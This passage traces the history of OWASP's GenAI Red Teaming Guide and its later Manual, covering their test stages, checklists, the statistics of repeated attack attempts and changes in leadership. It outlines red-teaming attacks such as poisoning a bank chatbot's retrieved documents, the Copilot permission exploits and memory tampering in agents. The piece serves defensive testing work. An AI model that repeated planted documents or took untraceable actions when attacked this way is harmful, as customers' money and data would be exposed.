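The announcement repeated the proposal's two main goals, a standard method and a standard set of tests, almost word for word. It added responsible disclosure, which usually means reporting a flaw privately before making it public, and a way to score flaws. Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. OWASP suggested extending it for language models and measuring each flaw's impact on the particular application.

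### A small first version

The group's meeting slides, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), contain two timetables. In the first, volunteers planned to finish a decent outline by 31 October and publish the guide on 19 February 2025. By 15 November they had moved publication to 12 March and planned a public draft for 20 December. OWASP (2025) announced the finished guide on 22 January, seven weeks before the revised date.

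Keeping the first version small probably helped. The slides include advice signed "Steve", presumably Steve Wilson, who reviewed the guide. He told the group to "keep the first version tight, and focused" and expand it later, because many others were working on the same subject. The plan was to define AI red teaming first, then write guidelines, a method and best practices. Metrics, datasets and collections of test prompts would come afterwards, which postponed much of the proposal's second goal.

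The slides also scheduled a testing guide for the Top 10, a detailed scenario and a second version of the guide for 2025. In November 2026, none of them was on the initiative's web page, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, although its list of publications went back to 2024.

Sankar was still presenting the work to the public that December, as the guest on the second episode of the OWASP project's Generative AI Security Podcast. The episode, *Effective AI Red Teaming Best Practices With Krishna Sankar* (2024), introduced the initiative. Its description mentions his background in autonomous systems and AI for financial services, and his passion for Lego. These details fit Volvo, U.S. Bank and the Lego competitions, so they strengthen the case that the OWASP lead and the U.S. Bank speaker are the same man. They also suggest that he had worked in finance before the end of 2024.

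### The four stages

The GenAI Red Teaming Guide divides testing into four stages. The tests in the right-hand column apply items from its checklists to the invented bank chatbot.

| Stage | What testers examine | A test for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model by itself | Does it give worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect? |
| Implementation | Guardrails and the documents the model retrieves | If someone plants a false price list among the bank's documents, does the chatbot repeat it? |
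| System | The surrounding software, suppliers and infrastructure | Can one user run up an enormous computing bill for the bank? |
| Runtime | People and other AI systems using the chatbot | Do staff approve its suggestions without checking them? |

A team can use what it learns at one stage in the next. If an attack works on the model alone, testers can try it on the complete chatbot to see whether the guardrails stop it. This helps separate theoretical risks from real ones and shows engineers whether to change the model, the software around it, or both.

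Some of the worst problems have little to do with the model. The guide's example is the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them exploited weak permissions on searches, which let the assistant find sensitive data. A team that tested only the model would probably have missed them.

The checklists are long, but they give little practical help. A typical item is "Testing recovery mechanism failures", with no explanation of how to do it. Another is "Testing for thermal/mechanical prompt attacks", which the checklist doesn't define. OWASP acknowledged this, describing the contents as "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies". Sankar and Dunn had wanted to supply the "how", so the guide only partly fulfilled their proposal.

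It also shows signs of haste. The advice on continuous monitoring refers readers to Appendix D, which is about agents, instead of Appendix C, which covers monitoring. But publishing early gave practitioners something to use and criticise, and OWASP asked them which risks it had missed.

### What survived, and what the group added

The group evidently built on the proposal when it wrote the guide. The guide's first seven references are the proposal's seven, in the same order, and include both of Sankar's collections on GitHub.

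The proposal's three dimensions, security, safety and trust, also appear there in nearly the same words. So does the idea that a red team should test guardrails as well as models. The argument about useful hallucinations is reduced to a one-sentence acknowledgment, without examples, that they may be beneficial in some scenarios.

The RAG triad also survived, but in two versions. The main text lists factuality, relevance and groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support the answer). An appendix lists the usual three checks under the name "LLM Alignment Triad", so a tester could reasonably be unsure which version to use.

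The group corrected some of the proposal's weaker points. The proposal defined AI red teaming as work by "human testers", but the guide's definition combines human expertise with automation and AI tools. The guide also replaces the claim that traditional red teams use random inputs with a conventional account of how they work, from reconnaissance and breaking in to moving between machines and extracting data. Its essential techniques do not include knowledge graphs and implicatures, which Sankar and Dunn had made central to their first difference.

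The largest addition is agents, which the proposal did not discuss. A language model alone only produces text, but an agent uses a model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. If the bank's chatbot could move money as well as answer questions, a successful attack could empty an account. The guide lists twelve kinds of test for agents, including tests for tampering with an agent's memory, exploiting several agents together, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. Testers also check that an agent leaves decisions to a person when it should.

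The other main addition is threat modelling, which means working out how someone could attack a system, or how it could otherwise cause harm, before deciding what to test. Sankar and Dunn had mentioned threat-modelling frameworks only as something to map to the Top 10. The guide has a section on threat modelling, built on four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The bank would probably start with attacks that reach customers' money or data, and test an internal tool for sorting documents later.

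The guide also covers language and culture in more depth. In one exercise, testers asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot about legal blood-alcohol limits. When they asked in English, it gave the limits for English-speaking countries. A driver in Japan who relied on that answer could break the law, even though nobody had attacked the chatbot.

### Why one try is not enough

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. The guide therefore recommends repeating each attack and setting a threshold for the result, such as flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts.

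The guide doesn't explain how much 15 attempts can establish. The following calculations are not in it, and they assume that each attempt is independent and has the same probability of success, *p*. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts works is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, a team that tries it 15 times has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of seeing it succeed at least once, and would miss nearly half of such attacks.

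If all 15 attempts fail, the attack may still work fairly often. To find the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with 15 failures, set the chance of that result at 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, and therefore *p* ≈ 0.18.

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 18%. The team would need 59 failures in a row to lower it to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

A single success proves that the attack can work, but not how often. With one success in 15 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The guide sensibly recommends further testing to see whether a result is reproducible. But if the attack exposes customers' accounts, one success may be reason enough for a bank to fix the weakness.

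Trying 500 prompts 59 times each takes 29,500 runs, and a person or a program has to judge every answer. Automated tools can do much of this work, but the guide warns that they vary widely in how well they judge results, so people still need to review the output.

Randomness also makes it hard to recognise an attack in progress. Suppose the bank's chatbot gets eight out of 100 questions wrong one week and 12 out of another 100 the next. Someone may have tampered with its documents, but if the true error rate were 10% in both weeks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The guide raises this problem and recommends statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring, but its appendix on metrics leaves the choice of thresholds for a future version.

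### Who wrote it, and who uses it?

OWASP lists 27 contributors to the guide, with Sankar first and Jason Ross second. The list is not alphabetical, so his place at the top probably reflects a large contribution, but OWASP does not explain the order or say who wrote which part. Dunn, Sankar's fellow lead, is fifteenth. Sotiropoulos, whose objections had reshaped the proposal, is not listed as a contributor or as one of the four reviewers.

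In the slides, an organiser tells volunteers to write whatever they think necessary, without worrying about wording or overlap, and promises to merge the results. Whoever merged them must have had considerable influence on the text, but the slides don't name the organiser. Other contributors describe their roles modestly. Ross "helped author" the guide, according to his biography for RVASec, a security conference. The analyst Behnaz Karimi, in a speaker biography for an OWASP conference, mentions participating in its development.

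Independent assessments are scarce. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called the guide "so timely" and summarised it at length, but did not test its advice or criticise it. LevelBlue, which sells security services, also published a favourable summary. These articles show that the guide reached security professionals, but not that it works. No one appears to have published a comparison of teams that follow it with teams that don't.

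There is also little evidence of use. *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a post on a site for programmers, matches tests in the tool Promptfoo to categories under the heading "OWASP GenAI Red Team". This suggests that some testers organise their work around OWASP's material. But *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024) identifies Promptfoo's founder and chief executive as Ian Webster, and the guide's contributors include an Ian Webster. They are very likely the same person, in which case the tool's connection with OWASP is not independent evidence that the guide is widely used.

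In an OWASP press release (2026), the head of the data and security research laboratory at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, said that the company uses OWASP guidelines in its security evaluations. He did not name the red teaming guide, and Fujitsu had just become a sponsor of the project.

### New leads and a longer manual

By March 2026, Sankar and Dunn were no longer listed as leads. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation*, an earlier copy of the initiative's page, named Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross instead. Both had worked on the first guide, Kumar as a reviewer and Ross as a contributor, so the change looks like a handover within the group.

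OWASP does not appear to have announced when or why Sankar stepped down as a lead. The September 2024 announcement names him as one, and he introduced the initiative on the podcast that December, which leaves a gap of about 15 months. He may have stepped down soon after publication or stayed on for most of 2025. There is no evidence of a dispute.

Ross's background is closer to traditional red teaming than Sankar's. He tests and defends AI systems at Salesforce and has more than twenty years of experience in security. His 2026 speaker pages at RVASec and CyberRisk Alliance describe him as co-lead of the initiative.

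Other people hold similar titles. Felipe Campos Penha, an AI engineer at the food company Cargill, leads the initiative's work on code, according to a Meetup event page. That work includes the GenAI Red Team Lab, a set of isolated systems on which people can practise attacks. Karimi leads AI red teaming at the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project. Someone described as leading AI red teaming "at OWASP" could therefore hold any of several jobs.

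The initiative's publications have become more specialised. By March 2026 OWASP had released criteria for choosing a company or tool to do AI red teaming. That month it published a new classification of red teaming for agents, as part of a guide to security products.

The GenAI Red Teaming Manual followed, probably in the second half of June. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* did not list it in mid-June, but on 1 July NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that had contributed to the manual, described version 1.0 as newly released and open for public comment.

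The four stages of the 2025 guide tell a team which parts of a system to test. The manual's eight phases follow the work in order:

1. Planning and scoping: agree on the aims, team and rules.
2. Reconnaissance: learn how the system behaves and what protects it.
3. Surface mapping: find the places where someone could reach or influence it.
4. Exploitation: carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence and escalation: see whether an attack can outlast one conversation or lead to forbidden actions.
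6. Impact: measure the damage.
7. Evaluation and reporting: score and explain the results.
8. Remediation: fix the weaknesses and test again.

Judging by NeuralTrust's account, the manual is closer than the guide to the method Sankar and Dunn wanted. It covers how to score repeated attempts, including with pass@*k*, which is normally the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Teams also turn successful attacks into tests that run automatically when developers change the software, which is similar to Sankar and Dunn's proposal that red teams' findings should lead to new evaluations.

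The manual also brings back mapping, which Sotiropoulos had thought few people would use. It links its method to MITRE ATLAS, NIST's risk framework and two OWASP Top 10 lists, one of them for agents. NeuralTrust says it included the links because they make testing easier to trace and audit, which is the compliance use that Sotiropoulos had allowed for.

NeuralTrust sells security for AI systems, sponsors the OWASP project and was announcing its own contribution, so it had an interest in praising the manual. NeuralTrust mentions contributors from across the AI security community, but neither it nor OWASP's November page names them. It is unknown whether Sankar was one of them.
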